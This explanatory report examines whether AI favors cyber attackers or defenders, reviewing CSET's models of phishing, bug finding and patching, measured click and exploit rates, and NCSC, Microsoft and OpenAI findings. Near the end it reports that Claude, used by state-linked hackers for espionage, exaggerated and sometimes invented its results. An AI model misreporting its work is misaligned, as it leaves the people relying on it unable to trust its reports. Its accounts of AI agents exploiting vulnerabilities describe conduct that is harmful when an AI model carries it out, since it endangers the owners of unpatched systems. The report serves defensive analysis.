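# How cybersecurity experts judge whether AI favors attackers or defenders

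## What it means to say that AI favors attackers or defenders

Cybersecurity is the work of protecting computers, networks and data from theft, spying and disruption. Both attackers and defenders now use artificial intelligence. Criminals use it to write deceptive emails, and companies use it to sort alerts and repair software. Whether it helps attackers or defenders more is a question about the offense-defense balance, which is how easy or cheap it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. Andrew Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, traces this idea from the study of war to a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, who used it to assess how likely states were to fight. A common rule of thumb for land war is that an invader needs three times the defender's force. Many people believe the attacker has the advantage in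 cyberspace, though scholars have disputed this for decades.

Experts have used different methods to judge whether AI favors attackers or defenders. In 2022 Lohn and Krystal Jackson, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, built mathematical models of phishing, bug finding and patching. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published a threat assessment in January 2024. A month later Microsoft and OpenAI described how state hackers were using AI, and Google argued that AI could reverse the attacker's advantage. Comparing these judgments requires knowing the parts of an attack and which part each judgment concerns.

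### One intrusion, from start to finish

In an invented example, a foreign spy agency wants an engineering firm's designs. The spies begin with reconnaissance, reading conference programs and staff pages to learn who works on what. At this stage, the firm can do little more than watch its website's traffic for odd visitors and block some of them.

Next, the spies have to get in. One way is phishing, which means sending deceptive messages that trick people into giving access. The spies choose spear-phishing, which means tailoring the message to one person, and send an engineer a conference invitation with a document attached. A mail filter may stop it, or the engineer may find it suspicious and report it. If the engineer opens the document, it runs an exploit, which is code or a technique that uses a vulnerability. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker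 can use. The spies could instead aim an exploit at one of the firm's internet-facing servers. Either exploit fails if the firm has already installed the patch, a software update that fixes the vulnerability.

If it works, the spies install a hidden program that contacts their server for instructions. Antivirus software may catch the program, and a firewall may block the outgoing connection. The spies then use stolen passwords to move through the network until they reach the machine that holds the designs. The firm can limit which accounts open which files, and it can plant a decoy machine that no honest employee would touch. Finally, the spies collect the files, encrypt them and send them out. The firm can still slow large transfers or require a person to approve them, and it may notice something wrong in its logs.

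Security staff call this sequence the kill chain, a military term that Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011), adapted to intrusions at the defense contractor Lockheed Martin. They divided the sequence more finely, into seven stages, and listed the defender's options at each. According to Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013), the company used the kill chain that same year against an intruder who was working inside its network with valid credentials. The security team at first mistook the activity for a new colleague's, and the company's director of cybersecurity said they almost missed it.

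### One vulnerability, from discovery to patch adoption

Before anyone could write the exploit in the spies' document, somebody had to find the flaw it uses. A standard way to find flaws is fuzzing, which means feeding a program random or altered inputs until it misbehaves. Much of this work used to be manual and covered only parts of the code. Jun (2024), in *How Will AI Change Cyber Operations?*, expected language models to generate the inputs at scale, so that researchers could test entire code collections. AI has since gone well beyond that. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser (Nguyen, *Scaling Intelligence*). Mythos did this as an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task of many steps with little human direction.

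A flaw is called a zero-day as long as no fix exists. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker, but criminals don't, and governments may or may not. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use, and China has different rules. Jun argues that because of these differences, a general rise in discoveries may help some state hackers more than others.

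Once the maker releases a patch, the flaw is effectively public, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what changed and write an exploit for every machine that still runs the old version. Installing the patch on those machines, called patch adoption, protects them but is often the slow part. Updates may require restarts, and a bad one can do as much harm as an attack. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines. Jun notes that patching can take months or even years when other systems depend on the software.

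The effect of faster discovery therefore depends on when in a program's life someone finds the flaw. A maker that finds it before release can usually fix it cheaply, and customers don't have to do anything. If the product is already running in ten thousand hospitals, attackers try to exploit the flaw before the hospitals install the fix, and they need only a few hospitals to be slow. A commentary in Small Wars Journal (2026) concluded from Mythos that militaries can no longer count on patching flaws before an enemy exploits them, and should prepare to keep operating with intruders inside their systems.

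### The defender's dilemma and the old reply

The defender's dilemma is the claim that a defender must succeed every time while an attacker needs to succeed only once. It is much older than current AI systems. Howard and LeBlanc's *Writing Secure Code* (2002), a handbook for programmers, gives this as its first principle: "The defender must defend all points; the attacker can choose the weakest point." The book adds that attackers can look for flaws nobody knows about, attack whenever they like and ignore the rules.

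The counterargument is nearly as old. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, pointed out that an intruder leaves many traces and the defender needs to notice only one to start responding. The further the intruder spreads, the more traces there are. Hutchins and colleagues made the same point about the kill chain, the sequence of steps in an intrusion. One successful countermeasure at any step breaks the sequence, so they concluded that such intruders have no inherent advantage. The defender also controls the network, and decides which machines connect to which, what the logs record and how fast files can leave.

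That control can be limited. Bejtlich conceded that security teams often cannot see into the machines they protect, because other departments own them. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who ran the US National Security Agency's hacking team, as saying that his people took the time to know a network better than its designers did. Sometimes an attack also has no chain of steps for defenders to break. The Heartbleed flaw, for example, let anyone who could reach a vulnerable website read other users' private data directly.

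The maxim and the reply are both correct, and they fit in one formula. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, supposes that a target has n layers of defense, that each fails against a given attempt with probability p, and that attackers make N independent attempts. The probability L that at least one attempt gets through every layer is

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

An attacker needs only one success among N attempts, but each attempt must get past all n layers of defense. If each layer fails independently with probability p, an attempt succeeds with probability p^n. With ten weak layers that each fail 43 percent of the time, five attempts have about a 0.1 percent chance of producing a breach. If the number of attempts grows a millionfold, to five million, adding 17 such layers, for a total of 27, keeps the risk at or below that level.

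This is good news for defenders only if the attempts are independent, and AI agents may learn from their failures. Lohn also models that case, by assuming that a layer, once broken, stays broken for that attacker. Every layer then falls eventually unless the defender catches the attacker first. If 15 layers each take about 20 tries to break, and each try has a 5 percent chance of detection, 100,000 separate attackers have less than a 5 percent chance of a single breach between them. Lowering the chance of detection to 1 percent in the same formula makes a breach practically certain. Lohn sounded more worried that December in *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), an op-ed for *The National Interest* in which he warned that large numbers of adaptive attackers could break layered defense.

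### Four things "favors" can mean

People who say that AI favors attackers may mean that exposure has grown, with more machines having a flaw that somebody can exploit today. They may mean uplift, which is how much more an attacker can do with AI than without it. Uplift depends on the kind of attacker, so it has no single size. They may also mean that more attacks are actually succeeding, or that attackers will be better placed in the long run, once both sides have adapted.

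A single event can favor attackers in one of these senses and defenders in another. Suppose an AI tool finds a flaw in a mail program that runs on 100,000 machines. The maker publishes a patch the next day, and after a month 60,000 owners have installed it. The other 40,000 machines are now open to anyone who has worked out the exploit, which nobody had done before, so exposure has moved in the attackers' favor. Uplift depends on who is attacking. A beginner who gets a working exploit from a chatbot gains a great deal, while a spy agency that can write its own saves only a few hours. The number of successful attacks may not change if criminals are making easier money elsewhere that month. Five years later, the old version is gone and the maker runs the same tool on every new version before release, so defenders have gained in the long run.

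Experts often judge the advantage differently for different periods or tasks. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, expects AI to make flaws easier and cheaper to exploit but thinks the longer-term effect could be positive if software makers use the same tools, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats*. Withers argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that AI has helped defenders so far but that more autonomous models could give attackers the advantage. In Computer Weekly's *Ciaran Martin* (2025), Martin, who founded the NCSC, said that AI greatly lowers the cost of doing something disruptive, but that scanning for vulnerabilities should on the whole favor defenders. He thought it was too early to tell who has the advantage overall.

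Counts of attacks need careful interpretation, even though they look like the firmest of the four kinds of evidence. Jun cites an industry report that phishing emails rose by 1,265 percent after ChatGPT's release. That figure counts attempts, so it doesn't show how many people fell for the emails or how many would have received such emails anyway. Counts can also miss successful espionage, because victims are less likely to notice and report it than other kinds of attack.

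### Forty-four effects and no single answer

Lohn's 2025 study is the broadest attempt to break the question into parts. From the literature, he collected nine reasons why cyber offense might have the advantage and nine why defense might. He added 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict that Jervis, Jason Healey and Divyam Nandrajog had gathered. He asked how AI would strengthen or weaken each one at four levels of progress: the error-prone assistants of early 2025, AI reliable enough to work unsupervised, AI equal to the best human experts, and AI held back only by hard limits such as bandwidth and mathematical proof. He used a list of AI's likely strengths and weaknesses, from speed to confident errors, to guide his analysis.

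Whether an argument favors attackers or defenders can depend on how capable the AI is. One of the nine points for defense is that defenders control how their systems are set up. AI assistants like those of 2025 already help moderately skilled staff configure these systems better. With expert-level AI, a small organization could protect itself about as well as a large company, and might even be harder to break into because it has less to attack. But the best human attackers are commonly thought to get into any target eventually, so expert-level AI attackers might too. Whether they would depends on how many undiscovered flaws remain after defenders have searched with the same tools, which nobody knows.

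Lohn listed 44 expected effects. CSET's shorter version, *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), sorts its findings into five groups. The table gives one effect from each group.

| Group | Expected effect | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Digital ecosystem | AI adds to the code and services that somebody has to protect | Attackers |
| Hardening | AI helps overworked staff install patches and updates faster | Defenders |
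| Tactical engagements | Defenders can run powerful AI on large servers, while intruders must keep their computing and data transfers small to avoid alarms | Defenders |
| Incentives | Easier tools bring in people who could not attack before | Attackers, unless hardening blunts the tools |
| Strategic effects | Faster preparation lets a state fit a cyberattack to a crisis already under way | Attackers |

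Lohn concludes that the question is too broad to have a single answer. His method partly guaranteed this conclusion, because he did not judge whether the arguments he collected were valid or how much each one mattered, and so could not combine the 44 effects into a total. His thought experiment supports the conclusion better. Suppose AI made all cyber activity much cheaper. Defenders would save more than attackers because they spend far more. Attackers could put their savings into more attacks, which might steal more data but shut down fewer critical systems. Which side AI favored would then depend on whether one cares most about spending, stolen data or shutdowns of critical systems.

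Lohn leans toward defenders in the brief, writing that AI is likely to harden computer systems as long as it does not find new flaws faster than AI-equipped defenders can deal with them. Within a year, Mythos had made that condition harder to meet.

Jun, also at CSET, had already proposed in *War on the Rocks* that analysts stop trying to judge which side AI favors overall and look for especially vulnerable targets instead. She argues that AI mostly changes which targets attackers can exploit, and that incentives and existing constraints determine who becomes more vulnerable. Her clearest example is phishing. In an IBM study, a language model produced a phishing email in five minutes, while trained people took 16 hours. Studies of such emails found that slightly fewer recipients clicked on them than on human-written ones. That tradeoff suits a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files for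 money, because it sends emails indiscriminately. A spy agency gains much less because it has few targets and badly wants to stay hidden. Organizations facing ransomware gangs should therefore assume that some phishing emails will succeed, and spend more on stopping intruders from moving through their networks.

Judging the balance separately for each kind of target is more useful than any overall judgment to a hospital or ministry deciding what to protect first. It is less useful to people whose decisions affect every target at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that tools for finding vulnerabilities may also help malicious actors, and that policymakers, investors and researchers have to weigh whether defensive AI brings a net benefit. Anthropic faced that choice with Mythos and withheld the model from general release. Unless a developer controls access customer by customer,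 it cannot release a model to well-defended organizations and keep it from everyone who would attack the rest.

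## CSET's mathematical models of phishing, bug finding and patching

Before his broad 2025 study, Lohn used a narrower method with Jackson in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?* (2022). They took three parts of cybersecurity that researchers had already measured, described each with a short equation, and changed the inputs to match what AI might do. The equations are in their companion paper, *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), whose title has no question mark.

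CSET's researchers did not expect precise forecasts from their models, since both the inputs and the form of the equations are uncertain. They wanted people who disagree to identify which assumption they disagree about. For example, someone who expects AI to cause a wave of phishing break-ins has to say how many people will click, how many will report the email, and what a report achieves. Anyone can also put newer numbers into the same equations.

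### Phishing: clicks against alerts

The attacker in the phishing model wants at least one employee to click before anyone raises the alarm. Lohn and Jackson assume that a single reported message lets the defenders find all the others, for instance by searching for the same link. If each message gets a click with probability c and sets off an alert with probability a, the probability of an undetected intrusion after N messages is

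P = [1 − (1 − c)^N] × (1 − a)^N

The part in square brackets is the chance that somebody clicks. It climbs quickly with the first few messages and then levels off, because the attacker needs only one click. The other part is the chance that nobody raises the alarm, and it shrinks with every message. Their product therefore rises and then falls, so there is an optimal number of messages for the attacker to send.

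For phishing without AI, Lohn and Jackson assume that 3 percent of recipients click, people report 1.5 percent of messages and software catches 1 percent. The attacker then does best with 26 messages, which give a 28 percent chance of getting in unnoticed. If AI writes as well as a human spear-phisher, they assume 30 percent click and only 0.5 percent report, and nine messages give an 84 percent chance. If detection software also improves until it catches a quarter of the messages, the best number drops to two and the chance returns to 28 percent. (The table in Lohn and Jackson's brief prints a human alert rate of 1.5 percent in the AI row. That must be a slip, because with 1.5 percent the formula never gets above 77 percent.)

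The attacker's best chance is 28 percent in both cases because it depends almost entirely on the ratio of alerts to clicks. In this example, AI raises the click rate tenfold and the better detector raises the total alert rate about tenfold, which restores the old ratio. If alerts and clicks are equally likely, the attacker's chance cannot exceed 25 percent, however persuasive the emails are.

Lohn and Jackson drew their main conclusion from the small number of messages. A person can write nine emails without AI, so organizations that skilled attackers already target should not see a drastic change. The ones at risk are obscure organizations that nobody would have spent an afternoon writing to. CSET's one-page summary, *Cyber Swords or Shields?*, predicts from this "only a limited increase in intrusions". That is hard to reconcile with a jump from 28 to 84 percent. The prediction holds for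 organizations that already receive good spear-phishing, or if detectors improve a great deal, but Lohn and Jackson conceded that 25 percent detection might be too optimistic.

The model also treats an employee's report of a phishing email as a complete defeat for the attacker, however late it comes. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of a year of investigations by Google's incident-response company Mandiant, describes how criminals who break in often pass their access to a second group. The median time before they did so fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, so an employee who reports the email a few hours after it arrives may be too late.

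### Measured click rates

Two experiments have since measured values that Lohn and Jackson had to guess. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) divided 101 people into four groups. Fully automated AI emails got 54 percent of recipients to click, the same share as emails by human experts, while a control email got 12 percent.

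In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested phishing emails on about 7,700 employees of a German university. Their program searched the web for each person's email address, then used language models to write a short profile and an email tailored to it, at about three cents per email. Ten percent of recipients clicked, compared with about 4 percent for generic emails, whether a person or a model had written them. A security researcher also wrote 100 personalized emails by hand from the same kind of information, and 24.2 percent of those worked.

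Ten percent is probably the better input for the formula, because the sample is far larger and the emails arrived while people were doing their ordinary work. It may well be too low for a determined attacker, because the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming and the team used only models it could run on its own machines. When the team tested its emails against the university's commercial filter, the filter flagged 1 of 3,949, which is worse than both Lohn and Jackson's starting assumption for software detection and their hopeful one.

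With these click and filter rates, and Lohn and Jackson's 0.5 percent rate for human reports, the AI attacker's chance of success peaks at 82 percent, with 29 messages, and the human writer's at 91 percent, with 14. At the researcher's pace of seven minutes per email, those 14 messages take about an hour and 40 minutes of skilled work, while the AI's 29 cost less than a dollar. An attacker willing to spend that time on a target therefore wouldn't improve their success rate by using this AI. The AI makes a difference for targets that were not worth the time, as Lohn and Jackson expected.

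The weak point in this calculation is the human alert rate, which Czybik and colleagues did not measure. *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026) by Pistachio, which sells security training, covers 123,692 users and finds that more people report their first simulated phishing email than click on it. If that were also true of AI spear-phishing, the attacker's chance would fall below 25 percent. But simulated emails are often easier to recognize than a message about the recipient's own research, so the true figure could be anywhere between these results.

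Data on actual break-ins don't yet show a surge in successful email phishing. Kutscher reports that email phishing started only 6 percent of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, while phishing by telephone started 11 percent. Kutscher attributes the shift to better automated email defenses. According to Mimecast, an email-security company, Verizon's annual study of breaches found that the amount of AI-assisted text in malicious emails had doubled without a measurable rise in their success rate. These findings are consistent with the forecast of a limited increase, but they don't show how much of the result is due to filters and how much to attackers' preferring the telephone. Czybik and colleagues note that the names of their invented senders would have exposed the campaign once somebody noticed a pattern. Lohn and Jackson's advice that organizations should share such details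 quickly therefore still makes sense, even where a filter can't distinguish AI-written text from a colleague's writing.

### Bug finding: speed against creativity

People who search a program for vulnerabilities find the easy ones first. Lohn and Jackson describe the number of new finds per week, R, after t weeks of searching as

R = C × t^(−α)

C is roughly the number found in the first week, and α sets how quickly the finds dry up. Adding up the weeks from week 1 to week T gives a total of

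S = C / (1 − α) × [T^(1−α) − 1]

In CSET's model, simple fuzzing has an α of 3 and a C of 85.5. The fuzzer finds 36 flaws in the first 18 days, but its total levels off near 43. Bug-bounty programs, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have an α of about 0.4 and a C of about 6. The bounty hunters as a group start slowly, but they find roughly 97 flaws in a year and 416 in ten years, and at the end of the decade they still find one every two weeks.

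The two cases fall on either side of an α of 1. Above 1 the total approaches a limit, and below 1 it keeps growing for as long as the search lasts. (No real program has infinitely many flaws, but Lohn and Jackson saw no sign that human searchers were running out.)

Lohn and Jackson therefore conclude that speed favors defenders. A software maker with a very fast fuzzer can find nearly everything the fuzzer will ever find before releasing the program, leaving almost nothing for an attacker who later runs the same fuzzer. A creative searcher (one with a small α) keeps finding flaws after millions of people have installed the program, and each find starts a race between patching and exploitation. Lohn and Jackson give the example of an AI with the bounty hunters' C and a tenth of their α. By the formula, it would find about 270 flaws in the first year and 2,500 in ten. They advise funders to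 pursue faster tools and to be cautious about creative ones.

The fuzzing and bounty figures are less comparable than they look, because C and α both depend on the software as well as the searcher. The estimate of C for fuzzing comes from a single video-processing program, FFmpeg, while the bounty figures come from other software. Speed alone also doesn't guarantee safety. An AI ten times faster than the bounty hunters but no less creative would still find flaws after release, and it would find more of them than the hunters do.

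A more basic problem is that the equation counts the flaws found, but a known flaw endangers people only until their machines get the fix. After a year, the bounty hunters find about 1.2 flaws a week. In Lohn and Jackson's patching model, patch adoption takes 144 days on average. At that pace, a machine would have about 25 known, unfixed flaws at any time. The more creative AI would find about 5 a week, leaving 105 unfixed. But if fixes arrived five times faster, that number would drop to 21, fewer than the bounty hunters leave at the slower pace. The case against creativity depends on fixes lagging behind discoveries. Lohn attached the same condition to his cautious optimism about defenders in 2025.

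Holding back creative tools is no longer much of an option. Anthropic's Mythos, which has found bugs in every major operating system and browser, is much closer to the creative searcher than to the simple fuzzer. Attackers will eventually search with such tools even if defenders don't.

So far, the extra bugs found have not led to a matching rise in attacks. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports 45 percent more published vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more that attackers were newly known to exploit. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 published flaws found with AI's help, or 1.3 percent, which is about the usual share. Cisco Talos (2026), the network company's threat research group, found a similar gap over a full year, when published flaws grew by 49 percent and exploited ones by 13 percent. These figures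 are only weakly reassuring, because attackers often start exploiting a flaw months or years after it is published.

Fixes already show signs of falling behind. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes backlogs of bug reports so large that the data-transfer tool cURL and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty closed their reporting programs.

### Patching: why adoption is the bottleneck

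Once a flaw is public, three delays decide who is in danger: the time it takes to write a patch, the time it takes to install it, and the time attackers need to write an exploit. A machine is exposed when it has no patch and an exploit exists. Lohn and Jackson treat the delays as independent, so that

share of machines exposed = share still unpatched × probability that an exploit exists

They fitted a curve to past data for each delay, with t now in days:

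- The probability that the maker has written a patch is 1 − e^(−(t/18.2)^0.57). Half of the patches exist within ten days.
- The share of machines that have installed an existing patch is 1 − e^(−t/144). It takes 100 days to reach half.
- The probability that somebody has written an exploit is 0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t). It reaches one half at about 50 days.

The total patching delay for a machine is the sum of the writing delay and the installing delay. Combining the curves, Lohn and Jackson find that exposure peaks at 41 percent of machines on day 55 and is still 8.5 percent after a year. The equations give these approximate values for day 100:

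| Case | Machines exposed at day 100 |
|---|---|
| All delays as measured before 2022 | 37% |
| Makers write patches instantly | 31% |
| Makers write patches and attackers write exploits instantly | 50% |
| Attackers write exploits instantly | 60% |
| Owners install patches five times faster | 10% |
| Attackers write exploits instantly, owners install patches five times faster | 15% |

Even AI that was perfect at writing patches would help defenders little, because for most machines a patch already exists and the owner hasn't installed it. If AI became equally good at writing patches and exploits, attackers would gain the advantage, since they can use an exploit at once while owners would still be slow to install the patch. Faster installation helps in every case, and even against instant exploits it brings exposure at day 100 well below the starting value, although every machine is still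 exposed at the beginning.

Lohn and Jackson's brief describes the effect of fivefold faster adoption as a "400 percent" decrease in exposure, and CSET's one-page summary repeats the figure. Exposure cannot fall by more than 100 percent, so Lohn and Jackson evidently mean that it falls to about a quarter of its earlier level.

All these figures cover only the flaws that became public before a patch existed, about 22 percent. For the other 78 percent, the maker has the patch ready on the first day, so the rows with instant patches describe them better and patch adoption matters even more.

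### Measured times to exploit

Exploits have come faster since 2022, though how much faster depends on the measurement. Google's threat intelligence group calculates the average time from a patch's release to the first exploitation. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, this average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. The negative numbers mean exploitation began, on average, before the patch was released.

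VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, measures the time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of exploitation. The median was 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025. It is this high partly because around 30 percent of the newly exploited flaws had been public for over a year. The share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication shows no clear trend. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, reports that it was 23.6 percent in 2024 and about 29 percent in 2025. It then fell back to 23.4 percent.

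Lohn and Jackson's curve estimates how likely it is that an exploit exists, whether or not anybody has used it, so none of these figures measures the same thing. The figures also don't show that AI caused the change. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

Experiments show more directly how AI can change the exploit curve. *ExploitGym* (2026) gave AI agents known vulnerabilities and two hours to exploit each one. With standard defenses off, Mythos exploited 157 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 exploited 120. With the defenses on, success rates were substantially lower but not zero.

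*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) tested whether AI agents could use public fixes for Linux, the system on which Android phones are built, to work out attacks on phones that lacked those fixes. The agents produced working exploits for 17 of 152 candidate flaws. The successful attempts took a median of 14.3 hours and $321, using models that anyone can buy access to. The fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Google's Pixel phones. The agents failed on most of the flaws, so assuming instant exploits still overstates the danger for a flaw picked at random. But an attacker can pick from the flaws with working exploits, and for those, the rows with instant exploits are now closer to reality than the first row.

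### Measured patch adoption

Installing patches has remained slow, with a partial exception for flaws on the list of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analyzes more than a billion records of these flaws from the security company Qualys. In 2025, 35 percent of the instances were still open 28 days after CISA had listed the flaw, compared with 82 percent on Lohn and Jackson's adoption curve. The curve would match the newer figure if its average delay were 27 days instead of 144, about the fivefold speedup that Lohn and Jackson imagined.

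These figures don't show that the problem has been solved, because they cover only the most urgent flaws and measure the delay from when CISA lists them, which may be long after the patch came out. The smooth curve also doesn't account for the machines that nobody fixes. With an average delay of 27 days, it predicts that only 2 percent of instances will remain open at day 100, but Abbasi finds a long tail of 9 percent, or 47 million instances, with no prospect of a fix soon.

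The share still open at day 28 was also up from 27 percent a year earlier. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) also reports from Verizon's study that the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 to 43 days, and that organizations fully fixed 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list, down from 38 percent. Abbasi blames volume, since defenders closed more instances than ever while the number they faced grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Qualys sells automated patching, so it benefits from the conclusion that people can't keep up, but the figures worsened whether or not volume is the cause.

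Lohn and Jackson modeled bug finding and patching separately, with a fixed speed of patch adoption. If Abbasi is right about volume, they left out an important connection, because a large number of new finds slows adoption and so makes creative bug finding more dangerous than either model suggests alone. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, in which software vulnerabilities overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in, covers incidents only up to October 2025, before the surge in AI bug finding.

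The conclusion that adoption matters most has therefore held up best of the three, although installing a patch quickly does not help against an attacker who strikes before the patch exists. The claim that writing patches faster would bring little benefit is less certain. It relied on software makers having a patch ready for nearly four in five flaws when they became public, and makers who cannot read all their bug reports may not manage that. CISA now advises patching the most dangerous flaws within three days. Phone owners could not have followed such advice for the Android flaws that Shehada and Qian studied, because a Linux fix has to be added to Google's and the phone maker's own versions of the software before owners can install it.

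## What the NCSC, Microsoft and OpenAI reported about attackers' use of AI

Lohn and Jackson calculated what AI would do under stated assumptions. Governments and technology companies can also observe how attackers use it, and two reports from early 2024 drew on such observation. The NCSC published a two-year forecast on January 24. On February 14, Microsoft and OpenAI described five groups of state hackers whose accounts OpenAI had closed.

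### The NCSC's forecast of January 2024

The NCSC's assessment team combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources. Outsiders cannot check the classified part, but they can hold the team to its wording. In the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), the team used a standard British intelligence scale, on which each term stands for a range of probabilities:

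| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

The NCSC was almost certain that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. It expected attackers to improve their existing methods rather than invent new ones. It was less sure about ransomware, but thought AI would likely add to the threat by helping criminals get into networks. These forecasts assumed no breakthrough in what the NCSC called "transformative AI".

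The team also estimated the uplift from AI for three kinds of attacker at five stages of an attack:

| Stage | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organized crime | Less-skilled hackers for hire, petty criminals, activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, other deception, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift (from a low base) |
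| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift (from a low base) |
| Moving through the network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

From lowest to highest, the grades are minimal, moderate, "uplift" and significant. Novices gain most in phishing, because a language model removes the spelling and translation mistakes that used to give them away. Every kind of attacker gains in stealing data, because AI can quickly summarize files and pick out the valuable ones. The grades measure improvement, so a novice who gains a lot may still be much less dangerous than a spy agency that gains a little.

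The team considered more advanced uses of AI unlikely before 2025. AI might write malware that evades security filters, but the team thought this would require training it on good examples of working exploits. It saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had large enough collections, but expected other attackers to lack the data, expertise or money.

The table doesn't quite match the text on malware and exploits. It shows more uplift for novices than for organized criminals, but the team wrote that any limited gain in this area would highly likely go only to attackers who were already capable. Perhaps novices gain by buying AI-enabled tools from capable groups, since the team was almost certain that those groups would sell them.

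These findings don't show whether AI favors attackers or defenders overall, because the table has no column for defenders. The team wrote that defensive uses of AI would offset the effect on the threat, but that more work was needed to find out by how much. The balance could therefore move toward defenders even if attackers gained in every cell of the table.

### Five groups of state hackers

Microsoft and OpenAI had a narrower view than the NCSC, but they could see what particular hackers typed. Microsoft tracks more than 300 groups, 160 of them tied to states. Its analysts started with infrastructure they had already linked to known groups and passed what they saw to OpenAI, which looked for malicious use of its services. The table combines Microsoft's account with OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024).

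| Group | Country | What it used the models for |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russia (military intelligence) | Research on satellite communication and radar, simple scripts |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Finding experts on North Korea, drafting likely phishing emails, understanding published vulnerabilities |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran (linked to the Revolutionary Guard) | Phishing emails, help with code, research on avoiding detection |
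| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Research on companies and security tools, scripts, translation, likely phishing content |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | Translating technical papers, looking up intelligence agencies and prominent people, fixing code |

Microsoft compared Salmon Typhoon's questions to search engine queries. When the group asked for code that looked malicious, the model refused. Microsoft and OpenAI had not yet seen any particularly novel attack techniques that relied on AI, and they had found no significant attacks using the models they monitored closely.

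OpenAI also wrote that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking. It had reached that conclusion in earlier tests of GPT-4 with outside security experts, who compared the model with publicly available tools. The hackers' behavior was consistent with those tests but adds little evidence, because people who are still trying out a tool may not have found its best uses.

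The method could catch hackers only if Microsoft already knew the group, the group used OpenAI's services and some trace connected it to an account. It missed hackers who used other companies' models or ran a model on their own machines. It probably missed the most capable users. If a state had trained a model on its own collection of malware, as the NCSC thought possible, OpenAI's records would not show it.

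The records also couldn't show how much the answers helped the hackers. Microsoft and OpenAI both sell AI, so the finding that hackers got little out of it was in their interest, though OpenAI conceded that it would not be able to stop every misuse.

Within these limits, the two accounts from early 2024 agree. Hackers were using AI to research targets, write phishing emails and get help with code, mostly tasks where the NCSC expected gains. But the NCSC draws on industry knowledge and may have heard from the same companies, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from independent sources.

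### The forecast about automated attacks

In 2024 the NCSC expected AI to help attackers mainly with deception. It updated that forecast in May 2025, writing in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that the most significant development would highly likely come from finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Pat McFadden, the minister who presented the update, called it a declassified intelligence assessment, according to Tech Monitor.

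Later events have supported that change of emphasis. Besides the flaws that Mythos found, AI helped people discover two critical vulnerabilities in a programming language that 70 percent of websites depend on. Governments and companies were working on urgent updates in late October 2026, according to ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026).

The team's forecast about automation is harder to score. It judged that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were unlikely up to 2027, which on its scale means a 25 to 35 percent chance. It expected that skilled people would still have to be involved, though they would experiment with automating parts of an attack. The team also warned that "technical surprise is likely".

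Six months later, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organizations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and stepped in for a few important decisions. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its output.

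The forecast still holds after this case if "fully automated" means that nobody has to step in. But the NCSC had described people automating elements of an attack, and here people supervised an AI that carried out most of it. The findings of Microsoft and OpenAI also became outdated quickly. 21 months after they reported that hackers seemed to be using AI like a search engine, Anthropic, which was also monitoring its own product for misuse, found hackers using AI to run an operation.

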